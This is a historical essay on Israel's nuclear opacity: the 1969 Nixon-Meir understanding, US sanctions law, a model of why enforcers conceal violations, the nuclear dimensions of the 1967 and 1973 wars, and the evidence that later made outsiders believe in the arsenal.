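The agencies' reply of late May is in the same declassified file as Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*, a memo by Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Everyone wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to make nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how to get there:

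- The State Department preferred to begin with persuasion. Its officials feared that a threat to withhold conventional arms would push Israel towards nuclear ones, and would be hard to defend while Arab attacks continued. They also wanted to save their leverage for an Arab-Israeli peace settlement.
- The Defense Department wanted to threaten the arms supply early. Its officials thought Israel would not stop unless it believed the United States was serious, and put the chance of avoiding a public confrontation at about 75%.

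One State Department bureau sided partly with Defense. Its officials wanted to remind Israel of Warnke's letter at the start, because otherwise the Israelis were unlikely to pay much attention.

The study also predicted that an Israeli bomb would not deter commando raids or shooting across the ceasefire lines, and that such attacks might even increase. It warned that if Israel announced a bomb, Arab governments might attack before it could build more, and the Soviet Union would probably feel compelled to respond. The study predicted that the Soviets would most likely hint that missiles were aimed at Israel, offer the Arabs general promises of support and send them better conventional arms.

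By the time senior officials met on 26 June, some were already lowering their demands. Packard suggested that if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program". A CIA general told the meeting that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. Packard still wanted to apply pressure, and on 14 July he warned Laird that failing to do so "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

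Kissinger was moving towards something close to what Packard feared. In a draft for the president dated 19 July, he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". According to The Washington Times (2009), he reasoned that an Israeli test or announcement could lead the Soviet Union to offer Arab states a nuclear guarantee. The United States could not control what Israel built, but it might persuade Israel to keep quiet about it. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, Kissinger (1969) concluded that Israel's silence would meet the American objective, because the international consequences would begin only when the programme became public knowledge.

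The same draft raises two good objections to this policy, at least if the United States told Israel about it. Telling Israel would create an "indefensible record" of the United States delivering Phantoms on condition that Israel didn't announce what it had. It would also let Israel tell the world "indirectly but unmistakably" about its weapons without breaking any promise. The second objection fairly describes how opacity came to work. Burr and Cohen could not establish whether Nixon ever received the memo, so it is better evidence of Kissinger's thinking than of Nixon's.

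Nixon had already made the most important decision by 16 July, when Kissinger told Richardson that the president was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage. Richardson and Packard still met Rabin on 29 July. Richardson read out a stern statement and asked whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them, and whether Israel would refrain from producing or deploying the Jericho missile. Rabin promised to pass the questions on. A month later he explained that the subject was difficult for his government so close to an election, and that Golda Meir, who had become prime minister that spring, would take it up with Nixon herself.

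### The meeting of 26 September

Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. State Department officials had advised Nixon to press her on all three questions, although they conceded in their background paper that "Israel might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Nobody has found a record of the conversation in either country's archives. Nixon told Ambassador Barbour that he had dictated one. When officials asked Kissinger for it that winter, he scrawled "have never seen" on the request. Meir never disclosed what they had discussed, and Rabin wrote in his memoirs only that the understandings were informal and unwritten.

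Historians have therefore reconstructed the bargain from what followed. The most direct evidence is a memo of 7 October in which Kissinger reminded Nixon that he had stressed to Meir one "primary concern", that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and not begin testing. The word "visible" brought the American position close to Rabin's 1968 definition.

Rabin's answers to Richardson's questions support the same conclusion. He told Kissinger informally that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972, and would leave the decision on the NPT to the government formed after the election. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin replied only that his government "preferred" its own wording.

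On 15 October Rabin formally told Richardson that introduction meant "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". Richardson politely called the reply "responsive and succinct", but two days later he wrote to Nixon that this part was "not directly responsive to our request".

Rabin pointed out that his wording followed the NPT, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. On a literal reading, Israel could never become a nuclear-weapon state, however many bombs it built. Kissinger chose to read Rabin's sentence more generously, as a private promise to keep the treaty's main obligation. He advised Nixon in November that this reading would put on "our internal record a rationale for standing down", meaning a reason to stop pressing Israel.

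On 23 February 1970 Rabin went alone to see Kissinger and told him that, in light of the September conversation, Israel "has no intention to sign the NPT". He also asked for an assurance that the United States would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger was noncommittal.

The White House also ended the visits to Dimona. The last team, in July 1969, had complained that it could not make a full examination and that its own government did not support a real inspection. Nobody told the officials who arranged the visits that they were over, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). One official was still trying to schedule another visit in June 1970.

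Cohen and Burr infer from this evidence that Meir openly or tacitly acknowledged Israel's nuclear capability and promised not to test or declare it, and that Nixon in return accepted it. They call this account of the conversation "informed speculation", but its main outline is convincing because it explains why several kinds of American pressure ended within months of the meeting.

The NPT is harder to reconcile with this account. In October Nixon approved a message to Rabin asking Meir to make "a vigorous personal effort" to win her cabinet's approval for the treaty. This would have been an odd request if Nixon had already agreed that she need not sign. Perhaps he made it for the record. But the understanding may also have been looser in September than it later became, and Israel may have been testing its limits when it refused the treaty in February and faced no consequences.

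### What Israel gained

The United States delivered the Phantoms without the conditions Warnke had tried to attach. American officials stopped demanding that Israel explain what it possessed, and Israel stayed outside the NPT without visible harm to its relations with Washington. Cohen and Burr add that the United States gave Israel some political cover at later conferences reviewing the treaty.

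In return, Israel agreed not to test, declare or display a nuclear weapon. The 1965 pledge had already ruled out most of this, but silence had now become an obligation to Israel's main arms supplier. An Israeli government that wanted to deter its enemies more openly would have to consider the effect on relations with Washington.

Israel's nuclear silence does not explain all the American weapons that followed. The United States was also arming Israel against Soviet clients, and Israel had supporters in Congress and among the public. The record shows only that senior American officials wanted to make arms conditional on nuclear restraint in 1968 and 1969, and that after the understanding they could no longer get a president to listen to them on the subject.

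The understanding soon affected what American officials would tell Congress. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's nuclear programme. The CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. State Department officials wanted a much vaguer answer, arguing that a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact" and cause trouble in the Middle East and among allies. Even in a classified hearing, the department refused to endorse the CIA's estimate.

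Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* in 2018 that Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump had each signed a secret letter renewing the arrangement. Israeli officials took the letters as a promise that the United States would not press Israel to give up its nuclear weapons while it faced threats to its existence. Neither government has published them, so outsiders can't check whether the text supports that reading.

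### Would an admission end American aid?

The text of the Symington and Glenn amendments does not support the claim, often made by commentators, that the United States keeps silent because its own laws would automatically cut off aid to Israel if either government acknowledged the arsenal. Commentators who cite such laws usually mean these two amendments, which Congress passed in 1976 and 1977 and later moved into the Arms Export Control Act.

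The Symington amendment, now headed *Nuclear enrichment transfers* in the U.S. Code, concerns countries that supply or receive equipment for enriching uranium without agreed safeguards. The Glenn amendment follows it in the U.S. Code, under *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*. It stops aid to a country if the president determines that the country has done one of these things:

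- supplied or received reprocessing equipment, materials or technology since August 1977;
- illegally exported American goods since August 1985 to help it make a bomb;
- given a nuclear device, or important design information or components for one, to a state without nuclear weapons;
- received such a device, information or components itself, or set off a nuclear explosion, while counting as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

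The list includes neither possessing a nuclear weapon nor admitting to having one. The last two items apply only to acts after the middle of 1994. The French-built separation plant at Dimona, finished in the 1960s, is also too old to count, though later purchases for it might not be. Because the law borrows the NPT's definition, Israel would remain a "non-nuclear-weapon state" even if it announced that it had nuclear weapons.

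These clauses take effect only when the president makes a determination, and they do not require him to look for evidence. Even after a determination in a reprocessing case, for example, he can continue aid by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or security, unless Congress votes within 30 days to stop him.

Under the Glenn amendment, a nuclear test would have much more serious consequences. Once the president determined that Israel had conducted one, he would have to end most aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit. He could delay the sanctions for 30 days of congressional session, but he could not waive them without a vote of Congress. India and Pakistan incurred sanctions after their 1998 tests, but by October 1999 Congress had given the president broad authority to waive them. The amendment therefore gives Israel a strong reason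 not to test, but only a weak reason to avoid acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons.

An acknowledgement could still endanger aid politically. A president who had officially confirmed the arsenal would find it harder to avoid questions about where the equipment came from, and members of Congress could demand a determination. Congress did exert some pressure over Israel's arsenal in 2026. But the outcome would depend on the evidence and the president's willingness to act on it.

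### Why an opponent of proliferation may keep a case quiet

A government may conceal a friend's violation as a favour, as Nixon appears to have done, but the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson think it may also do so to protect the rule itself. The usual view is that exposing violators strengthens a rule, because others can punish them and law-abiding states can see that cheats get caught. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) describes two ways exposure can weaken a rule. A state that learns of many violations may conclude that breaking the rule brings little disgrace (the "pessimism" mechanism), or it may learn that a dangerous neighbour is arming and arm itself in response (the "threat" mechanism).

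Their formal model has three states. The first may secretly break the rule. The second, the enforcer, sees whether it has done so and chooses whether to publish the evidence. If the enforcer publishes, the violator either gives in or continues and is punished. The third state, a bystander that can't see the violation for itself, then decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and is slightly worse off if it conceals a violation.

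Suppose, with invented numbers, that each complying state is worth 10 to the enforcer and that concealment costs it 1. Suppose also that the bystander will comply if it hears nothing. The enforcer's results are then:

| Situation | Publish | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| The violator would give in | 20 | 9 |
| The violator would carry on, but the bystander would comply anyway | 10 | 9 |
| The violator would carry on, and the bystander would copy it | 0 | 9 |

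Concealment is better only in the last row, where exposing one violation would produce two.

Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with thirteen cases of secret nuclear programmes since the late 1960s. They judged that the United States had concealed what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. These were also the five in which American officials thought the programme could not be stopped and feared that other countries would follow. The prediction matched all thirteen cases, but Carnegie and Carson coded the cases themselves and acknowledge that the United States had other sufficient reasons to stay silent about Pakistan.

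In 1969, a State Department planner wrote that a *known* Israeli capability would make other countries more likely to choose nuclear weapons and less likely to sign the NPT. The department's senior Middle East official feared that Arab states would seek a Soviet "nuclear umbrella" until they could build their own bombs.

One difficulty with the model is that it assumes the violator will not give in. American officials did come to believe this about Israel, but they never tried their strongest measure, withholding the Phantoms, which the Pentagon thought had a good chance of working. Nixon's refusal to use the aircraft as leverage thus helped make concealment the best remaining choice.

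Nixon may also have cared less about the rule than the enforcer in the model does. In February 1969 his White House forbade any plan to press other countries to sign the NPT. Morton Halperin, then on Kissinger's staff, recalled Kissinger telling him that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. Carnegie and Carson reply that Nixon's support for the treaty grew with time. Even so, if Nixon didn't much mind an Israeli bomb, he had little reason to confront Israel over it, whatever he thought about other countries following Israel's example.

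The theory also explains why American silence began better than why it lasted. In the model, concealment works by keeping the bystander uncertain. But in July 1970 *The New York Times* reported that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. Five years later, the State Department was still refusing to confirm it to Congress. By then its officials were less worried about revealing a secret than about giving official standing to a story that was already widely believed.

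Carnegie and Carson accept that once other states realise the enforcer hides some violations, they can no longer take its silence about a neighbour as a sign that the neighbour is complying.

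## The wars of 1967 and 1973

Israel fought two large wars with Egypt and Syria while its nuclear arsenal was new. In June 1967 it had two or three improvised devices, about a week old, which even the United States didn't know about. By October 1973 it had perhaps ten to twenty bombs, and Egypt and Syria attacked even though they believed Israel had them.

### What Egypt believed about Dimona

President Nasser first threatened a preventive war over an Israeli bomb in 1960 and repeated the threat early in 1966. Arab newspapers and scholars also debated the subject. *Arab Perceptions of Israel's Nuclear Posture, 1960-1967*, an INSS article by Ariel Levite and Emily Landau, describes their discussion of what Israel was building and why, what this would mean for the region, and how Arab states should respond.

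The Israeli researchers Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez think Nasser was well informed about Israel's nuclear plans. The Washington Times (2007), reviewing their book *Foxbats over Dimona*, describes a Soviet memorandum about a December 1965 conversation in which a senior Israeli adviser told the head of Israel's Communist Party that Israel intended to make its own atomic bomb. The news soon reached the Kremlin. In an essay for the History News Network, Ginor and Remez write that by mid-1966 Nasser had convincing reports from the Soviets and others that Israel was about to build a bomb, and that he had to decide whether to strike while he still could.

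Some Israelis thought Arab leaders believed Israel already had the bomb. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the cabinet minister Yisrael Galili, said in 1995 that "already in 1967 the Arabs thought that we had nuclear weapons". *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* (Raz, 2014) first published the remark. But this is an Israeli's impression of Egyptian thinking, and Egypt's own records are closed. There is better evidence that Egypt's leaders feared Israel would build a bomb than that they thought it already had one.

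Israeli intelligence officers did not take the threat of preventive war very seriously, since much of Egypt's army was fighting in Yemen, but they did worry about an air raid on Dimona. Yitzhak Rabin, then the army's chief of staff, feared that other countries would regard the plant as illegitimate and would stop Israel from retaliating if Egypt bombed it. In November 1965 he ordered a special intelligence effort, codenamed "Senator", to give early warning of a raid. A year later, when the project had not yet produced a weapon, he argued for limiting Israel's military response to Syria, partly because Dimona was "an ideal object for a limited attack".

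### The flights of May 1967

In mid-May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely warned Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Nasser moved his army into Sinai, asked United Nations peacekeepers to leave the border and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships.

On 17 May 1967 two Egyptian MiG-21 fighters flew over Dimona, too high and with too little warning for Israeli pilots to catch them. That night Prime Minister Eshkol and Rabin raised the air force's readiness, called up another armoured brigade and strengthened the guard at the plant. On 26 May four more MiGs entered Israel while ministers were meeting in Tel Aviv, and two of them headed for Dimona. Rabin took Eshkol aside and told him that Israel had intercepted a message about coordination between fighters and bombers. Another general thought that at least forty aircraft might attack the plant that night. Avner Cohen describes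 these events in the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War*, his introduction to a collection of testimony and documents.

The Israelis were probably right that an attack was close. Several senior Egyptians later said that their air force had orders to strike Israel on the morning of 27 May. The main targets were Israel's air bases, and Dimona was probably another. Nasser cancelled the operation at the last moment, after President Johnson warned him that an attack would be suicidal and the Soviet ambassador delivered a similar message at night. The two superpowers seem to have restrained him, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he was thinking of an Israeli bomb.

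Historians disagree about how much Dimona contributed to the 1967 war. Ginor and Remez go furthest, arguing that the Soviet Union planned an attack on the plant and flew its secret new MiG-25 over it, partly to scare Israel into striking first. The official Israeli histories do not support the claim about Soviet aircraft. Michael Oren, a historian of the war, has said he found no "documentary evidence" for the theory, according to Middle East Forum's *The Soviets' Six-Day War*.

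Egyptian records also count against the claim that Moscow deliberately instigated the war. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* cites Egyptian minutes of talks in Moscow on 26 May, at which the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Egypt's defence minister that "what you achieved is enough". A Soviet diplomat privately pleaded with the Egyptians not to start a war, and Soviet officials were slow to promise new weapons. This behaviour would have been odd if Moscow was pushing Egypt into battle, though it does not explain why Moscow had sent the false warning about Syria two weeks earlier.

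Elbahtimy (2018), in *Missing the mark*, concludes that Egypt's path to war resulted from miscalculation and that Dimona played only a marginal part. Cohen, in *Crossing the Threshold*, thinks Israel's fears for Dimona are essential to understanding how gravely it viewed the Egyptian build-up. Both could be right, since Elbahtimy is writing about Egyptian intentions and Cohen about Israeli fears. If so, Dimona helped to cause the war mainly by alarming Israel. Rabin's long secret testimony of 1969 casts some doubt on this, because he mentioned the danger to Dimona only three times, in passing. Cohen attributes the scant mention to the Israeli taboo on the subject, and Rabin's concern is plain in documents from May 1967.

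Azaryahu and Raz both count 1967 as a war that Israel's nuclear capability failed to deter. That seems unfair, because Israel struck first, on 5 June, and had told no enemy about the devices it had just assembled.

### The plan for an explosion in Sinai

In late May 1967, Colonel Yitzhak Yaakov, who linked the army with Israel's weapons industries, visited the hall where technicians were assembling a "spider-like" nuclear device. He decided that somebody ought to plan how to use it. Under the plan, which he described to Cohen in interviews in 1999, Israel would explode a device in an empty part of eastern Sinai, then Egyptian territory, to show its enemies what it had. Yaakov called the operation "Shimshon", Hebrew for Samson, who in the Bible pulls down a temple on his enemies and himself.

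Two Super Frelon helicopters, Israel's largest, would fly to the site. According to Cohen's essay on Israeli command and control, one would carry the device and the civilians who looked after it. The other would carry Yaakov and a team of commandos, signallers and medics, who would set up communications with the prime minister and the chief of staff. Rabin approved the plan, and Yaakov said that his team was ready when the war began. He wanted to give the prime minister a last resort if Israel was about to be destroyed.

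On 1 June Shimon Peres, who was out of government by then, proposed a nuclear test in southern Israel to frighten the Arab states out of going to war. Nobody took up the idea. Eshkol had long opposed a test, and used to ask those who favoured one, "Do you think that the world would congratulate us for our achievement?"

The evidence that Israel assembled nuclear devices is stronger than the evidence that it might have exploded one. Munya Mardor, who headed the weapons authority, published a diary entry for 28 May 1967 describing how teams assembled a "weapon system" and brought it to operational alert. Yaakov gave his account of Shimshon, the plan for a demonstration explosion, 32 years after the events, and had already written a fictional version in which he filled the gaps with guesses. He sometimes called Shimshon a genuine plan and sometimes an amateurish improvisation. Tzvi Tzur, a senior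 aide at the defence ministry, confirmed in 2001 that he had asked Yaakov and the head of the nuclear programme to find out whether a test was possible, "but not to do it". Cohen agrees with Tzur that Israel's leaders were not seriously considering a demonstration.

### Why Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973

By 1973 Egypt's new president, Anwar Sadat, had publicly acknowledged that Israel had nuclear weapons and claimed that Egypt's biological weapons were an effective deterrent against them. On 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights. Both armies were trying to recover land that Israel had taken in 1967.

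Israeli and American officials had expected deterrence to hold, mostly because of Israel's conventional strength. In *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, Cohen and Davis (2012) find that both countries' intelligence agencies thought an Arab attack would be illogical because Israel's forces were so much stronger. Quandt (2023), who handled the Middle East on the National Security Council staff at the time, writes that Prime Minister Golda Meir was sure Israel could easily beat Egypt again.

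Sadat planned a limited war, not the conquest of Israel. The Egyptian plan described by Raz was to advance about ten kilometres beyond the canal. On a more ambitious reading, the army would have stopped at the mountain passes 30 to 40 kilometres east of the canal, still deep inside Sinai. Syrian forces had orders to take the Golan but not to cross the Jordan River without further permission. These limits have three main explanations.

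Sadat went to war to break a diplomatic deadlock. In his memoirs he wrote that Henry Kissinger had in effect told him that the United States could do nothing for Egypt while it was the defeated party. A journalist who interviewed him in the spring of 1973 recalled that Sadat expected something like the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, a military defeat but a political victory. Egyptian documents that Israel captured during the war describe limited, mainly political aims.

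Egypt was weaker than Israel in conventional forces and had lost badly in 1967. It had since acquired Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank weapons that could blunt Israel's air force and armour, but an army relying on the missiles for cover could not safely advance far beyond their range. Yair Evron, an Israeli specialist, argues that Sadat never took the nuclear question into account because he did not expect to get beyond the Sinai passes anyway.

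Shlomo Aronson, another Israeli scholar, suggests that Arab planners thought a nuclear threat guarded Israel's pre-1967 borders, and so chose to fight on the edge of the occupied territories. The best evidence for this view is Sadat's reported remark to Ezer Weizman, an Israeli minister, in 1977 that he had never meant to go deeper into Sinai because "he knew what Israel had".

Egyptian sources mostly support the first two explanations. The memoirs of Sadat, his adviser Mohammed Heikal and his general Abdel Ghani el-Gamasy dwell on politics, Israel's conventional strength and the danger of American intervention. Sadat made the remark to Weizman four years after the war, and it reached historians through Israelis. There is much less evidence about Syria. Martin van Creveld, a military historian, wondered whether a hint about nuclear weapons had made Syrian tanks halt on the Golan on 7 October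 while there was still daylight. Heavy losses, fuel shortages and a habit of waiting for the next wave of troops would explain the halt just as well.

Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973*, think it reasonable that the bomb helped to limit Sadat's aims, but doubt that he paid it much attention while planning. Both can be true if he assumed that Israel would not use nuclear weapons to defend the Sinai. In the *p* × *q* × *L* model, *p* was high and *q* was close to zero. But an army too weak to reach Tel Aviv would have stopped in Sinai whether or not it feared a bomb, so the war cannot show how much that fear mattered. Settling the question would require a case in which an Arab army could have invaded Israel proper but chose not to.

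Raz blames opacity itself for the failure to deter, arguing that the policy took nuclear weapons out of the regional conflict and so let Arab leaders leave them out of their plans. But an open declaration would hardly have made a nuclear response to a canal crossing believable. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 even though Britain was openly a nuclear power.

### Dayan's proposal and Meir's refusal

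An attacker who keeps his aims limited is safe from nuclear retaliation only if the defender knows they are limited. Heikal wrote that Sadat sent word of his aims to Washington on 5 October, but an American official who remembered such a message thought it might have come after the fighting began. Raz believes Israeli leaders knew of the Egyptian plan, but they did not talk as if they did on 7 October, when Syrian forces were a few kilometres from towns in northern Israel.

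Meir met her senior ministers that afternoon. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, had been confident enough a day earlier to oppose calling up all the reserves. He had since visited both fronts and was talking about the fall of the "Third Temple", meaning the state of Israel. According to minutes quoted in *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013), Meir said there was no reason for the Arabs to stop, and Dayan added that they meant "to conquer Israel, to eliminate the Jews".

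The minutes end at 4:20, when most of the staff left the room. Historians rely for what happened next on Azaryahu, who heard about it from Galili straight afterwards. Dayan asked Meir to bring in Shalheveth Freier, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who was waiting outside, and to let him start preparing a nuclear demonstration. Dayan wanted to save about half a day in case a demonstration became necessary, but he was not yet asking to carry one out. Galili and Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, objected at once and told Meir to tell Dayan to "forget about it", and she did not let Freier in.

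Azaryahu was 91 when he told Cohen this on video in 2008, and the minutes show that he misremembered other parts of the meeting. But his account is supported by the private notes of Haim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, who wrote that Meir told him about Dayan's despair that Sunday. According to the notes, Dayan wanted to fall back on both fronts and, if that failed, to use "non-conventional means". That sounds more like using the bomb than demonstrating it, so the two accounts agree more about Dayan's mood and his talk of nuclear weapons than about what he proposed.

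Nobody knows what a demonstration would have involved. Cohen guesses that it would have been a night explosion high over empty desert, visible from Cairo and Damascus. He considers the proposal an act of despair that would have made Israel look beaten. Raz thinks it also fit Dayan's views, since he had favoured open nuclear deterrence for years. Galili and Allon had opposed relying on nuclear weapons for just as long and thought Israel could win with the forces it had. A demonstration would also have broken Meir's 1969 promise to Nixon just as Israel was asking him for arms.

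### The alleged nuclear alert

Meir's refusal contradicts a much better-known story. In 1976 *Time* magazine reported that she had allowed Dayan to have 13 atomic bombs assembled. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that her cabinet had armed nuclear missiles and aircraft, then used this to blackmail Washington into sending weapons. *Yom Kippur War* (2022), a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still presents a nuclear alert on Meir's orders as established.

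Colby and colleagues spent almost a year investigating for CNA, a research organisation that works for the American government. They searched open and classified American archives, interviewed former officials and held a workshop. They had only patchy access to Israeli evidence and did not pursue Soviet, Egyptian or Syrian archives. They reached these conclusions:

- Israel likely readied or checked its nuclear delivery systems, probably including its Jericho missiles, in the first days of the war. It did so as a precaution and was not trying to send a signal.
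- American intelligence very likely noticed, but the report had no significant effect on American decisions.
- Dayan may have given the order without Meir's approval. The evidence was too thin for a firm judgement.

The second conclusion rests on one witness, William Quandt, who remembered seeing an intelligence report, dated some time between 7 and 9 October, that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. He inferred that the warheads were nuclear because the missile was too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary explosives. No one has found the report. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, did not remember it, and Kissinger and his deputy denied knowing of any alert. Colby and colleagues reply that officials may have restricted, lost or forgotten such a sensitive document. Any of these could easily have happened, but the argument deserves little confidence because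 it could be used to explain away any missing evidence.

Raz thinks Quandt mixed up two events. Around 17 October an American satellite spotted Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt, and Israelis feared that they carried nuclear warheads. According to Yuval Ne'eman, Dayan's liaison with the Americans, Chief of Staff David Elazar had a Jericho battery deployed and ordered his men not to camouflage it. Elazar assumed that Soviet satellites would detect the missiles and that Moscow would tell Sadat, who would have to guess what they carried. Ne'eman said this was the first time Israel had deployed the Jericho. If he was right, the event Quandt reported is hard to date to the first week of the war, though a check on missiles in their shelters might not count as deployment.

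Raz's explanation is simpler, but it doesn't rule out quieter preparations. Ne'eman thought some precautions would have been normal. In his 2019 essay, Cohen mentions evidence that nuclear components went to air bases on 7 October, but concedes that it is not solid. The uncovered Jericho battery is the clearer example of how an opaque state can signal.

### Was the signal meant for Washington?

The political scientist Vipin Narang offers a more sophisticated version of Hersh's claim in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). He argues that a small nuclear state with a powerful friend may adopt a "catalytic" posture. In a crisis, it lets its friend see that it is preparing nuclear weapons. The friend fears what might follow and steps in with arms or diplomacy to prevent it. Narang reads Israel's conduct in October 1973 this way and sees the American airlift of weapons as the result.

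There is some evidence for this. Quandt wrote in 1991 that an American ambassador had heard Kissinger speak of "intimations" that Israel might "go nuclear" if it did not get equipment quickly. There is also an old rumour that Dayan discussed the weapons on a telephone line he knew the Americans were tapping, but the people who told Colby and colleagues about it had no firm source.

The evidence against an Israeli nuclear threat is stronger. Kissinger and Israel's ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, both denied that Dinitz had made one. The minutes of the committee that managed the crisis in Washington contain no discussion of Israeli nuclear activity, though its members discussed Soviet threats at length later that month. The director of the CIA said afterwards that "no blackmail was needed". Kissinger used the word "blackmail" in his memoirs, but Colby and colleagues think he was referring to a proposal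 that Meir fly to Washington during the war to plead for arms.

They also point out that the Americans decided on the resupply on 11 October and began the airlift in earnest on the 13th, days after the supposed alert. By then the Soviets were supplying the Arab armies by air and Sadat had turned down a ceasefire. But Nixon had already promised on 9 October to replace Israel's losses, just when a signal would have arrived, which weakens this argument. Still, nobody has found an official who said the promise had anything to do with missiles.

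A weaker form of the idea is still tenable. Quandt wrote that American officials knew, "without being told in so many words", that a desperate Israel might turn to its nuclear weapons, and that this created "a kind of blackmail potential". If he was right, the arsenal gave Washington another reason to keep Israel supplied, without Israel having to move any missiles. Historians can't easily test this, because officials would have had little reason to write down something they all took for granted.

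### Did the bomb bring Sadat to Jerusalem?

Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979. Admirers of Israel's nuclear policy sometimes credit the arsenal for the peace, arguing that Sadat had understood no Arab army could destroy a nuclear-armed Israel.

Sadat's remark to Weizman explained why he had stopped in Sinai in 1973, not why he wanted peace, so it does not support the claim that Israel's arsenal led him to seek it. He had known about the arsenal for years and still went to war. He was also seeking a settlement before the war began. According to Heikal, the message of 5 October offered serious negotiations if Israel withdrew from the occupied territories. By 1977 Egypt had regained some of its pride on the battlefield, the United States was willing to mediate, and Sadat had a real prospect of getting Sinai back. These changes explain his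 journey to Jerusalem without reference to Israel's nuclear weapons.

Reports of Dayan's wartime proposal came out in 1976. According to Raz, they reportedly caused anxiety in Cairo and strengthened the officials who wanted Egypt to develop its own nuclear weapons.

The arsenal may have mattered more to Israel's side of the bargain. Dayan believed that with open nuclear deterrence, Israel would need defensible borders less and could more easily return to those of 1967. He was foreign minister when Israel agreed to give back Sinai. There is no evidence that his argument persuaded the rest of the cabinet, and Israel never adopted the open deterrence it depended on.

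## How outsiders came to believe in the arsenal

Anwar Sadat spoke publicly of Israel's nuclear weapons before he went to war in 1973, and Egyptian officials had worried about Dimona for years before that. But most of the public evidence came out after the war. Over the next twelve years or so, two American disclosures, an Israeli president's remark, a flash seen by a satellite and a technician's photographs turned a common suspicion into near certainty.

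Evidence should change an observer's mind only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if Israel has the bomb than if it doesn't. A remark is weak evidence, however dramatic, if an unarmed Israel would have been just as glad to make it. Two reports from the same source should count for hardly more than one.

### What American and Israeli officials let slip

In August 1974, three months after India's first nuclear explosion, American intelligence agencies finished a secret estimate of which countries might build the bomb next. "We believe that Israel already has produced nuclear weapons," they wrote. They believed this because Israel had acquired large quantities of uranium, partly by clandestine means; its work on enriching uranium was ambiguous; and it had invested heavily in a missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. They did not expect Israel to confirm that it had the weapons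 by testing one or threatening to use one, "short of a grave threat to the nation's existence".

Nobody had seen a bomb, so the analysts inferred that Israel had one from its uranium, its enrichment work and its missile. The missile was the strongest evidence, since a costly and inaccurate rocket makes little sense with ordinary explosives. The uranium and the enrichment work would also fit a country that was only preparing to build a bomb. The analysts presumably knew more than they listed, so an official who read the estimate had good reason to be fairly confident that Israel had nuclear weapons. The public could not read even a summary until January 1978, when the CIA released one, apparently by mistake, in response to a freedom of information request.

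In December 1974, President Ephraim Katzir told a group of visiting science writers that Israel had always meant to develop a nuclear potential and now had it. Katzir was a distinguished biophysicist, though his office was largely ceremonial. Officials then said he was referring to the general abilities of Israeli scientists. His remark was only weak evidence that Israel had nuclear weapons. A nuclear "potential" is less than a weapon, and Shimon Peres had been arguing since the early 1960s that Israel gained by keeping Arab governments worried, so an Israel without bombs might have wanted its president to say the same thing.

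The first public figure for the size of the arsenal came from the CIA. In March 1976 Carl Duckett, its deputy director for science and technology, told a private gathering of aerospace engineers that Israel had 10 to 20 nuclear weapons ready for use. *The Washington Post* printed the figure within days, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, took responsibility for the lapse. Duckett's statement was much stronger evidence than Katzir's remark, because he had access to the secret reports and no obvious reason to exaggerate. The figure was also plausible, because Dimona was designed to make about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, which would be enough for about twenty bombs after ten years.

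The 1974 estimate, released two years after Duckett's talk, was an older version of the same agency's opinion, though newspapers treated it as fresh confirmation. Duckett had been convinced since 1968, partly by the physicist Edward Teller, who had talked to Israeli scientists. Outsiders in 1978 therefore had one well-informed source, the CIA, whose work they could not check.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

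A nuclear test would have been the most direct evidence, and many specialists think a satellite detected one. The United States had built its Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere or in space. They carried light sensors called bhangmeters, which measured changes in brightness over tiny fractions of a second. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The fireball shines for about a thousandth of a second, until the shock wave heats the surrounding air enough to make it opaque, which hides the hotter fireball inside. As the shock wave spreads and cools, the air clears and the fireball produces a second, longer flash.

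The satellite Vela 6911 recorded such a double flash at 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979. Vela satellites had already detected dozens, all from known tests. *Report on the 1979 Vela Incident* (Sublette, 2001) explains that their light sensors, called bhangmeters, took no pictures and could not show where the light came from. The first descriptions therefore placed the flash in either the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. Analysts later used underwater sound to place it near South Africa's Prince Edward Island.

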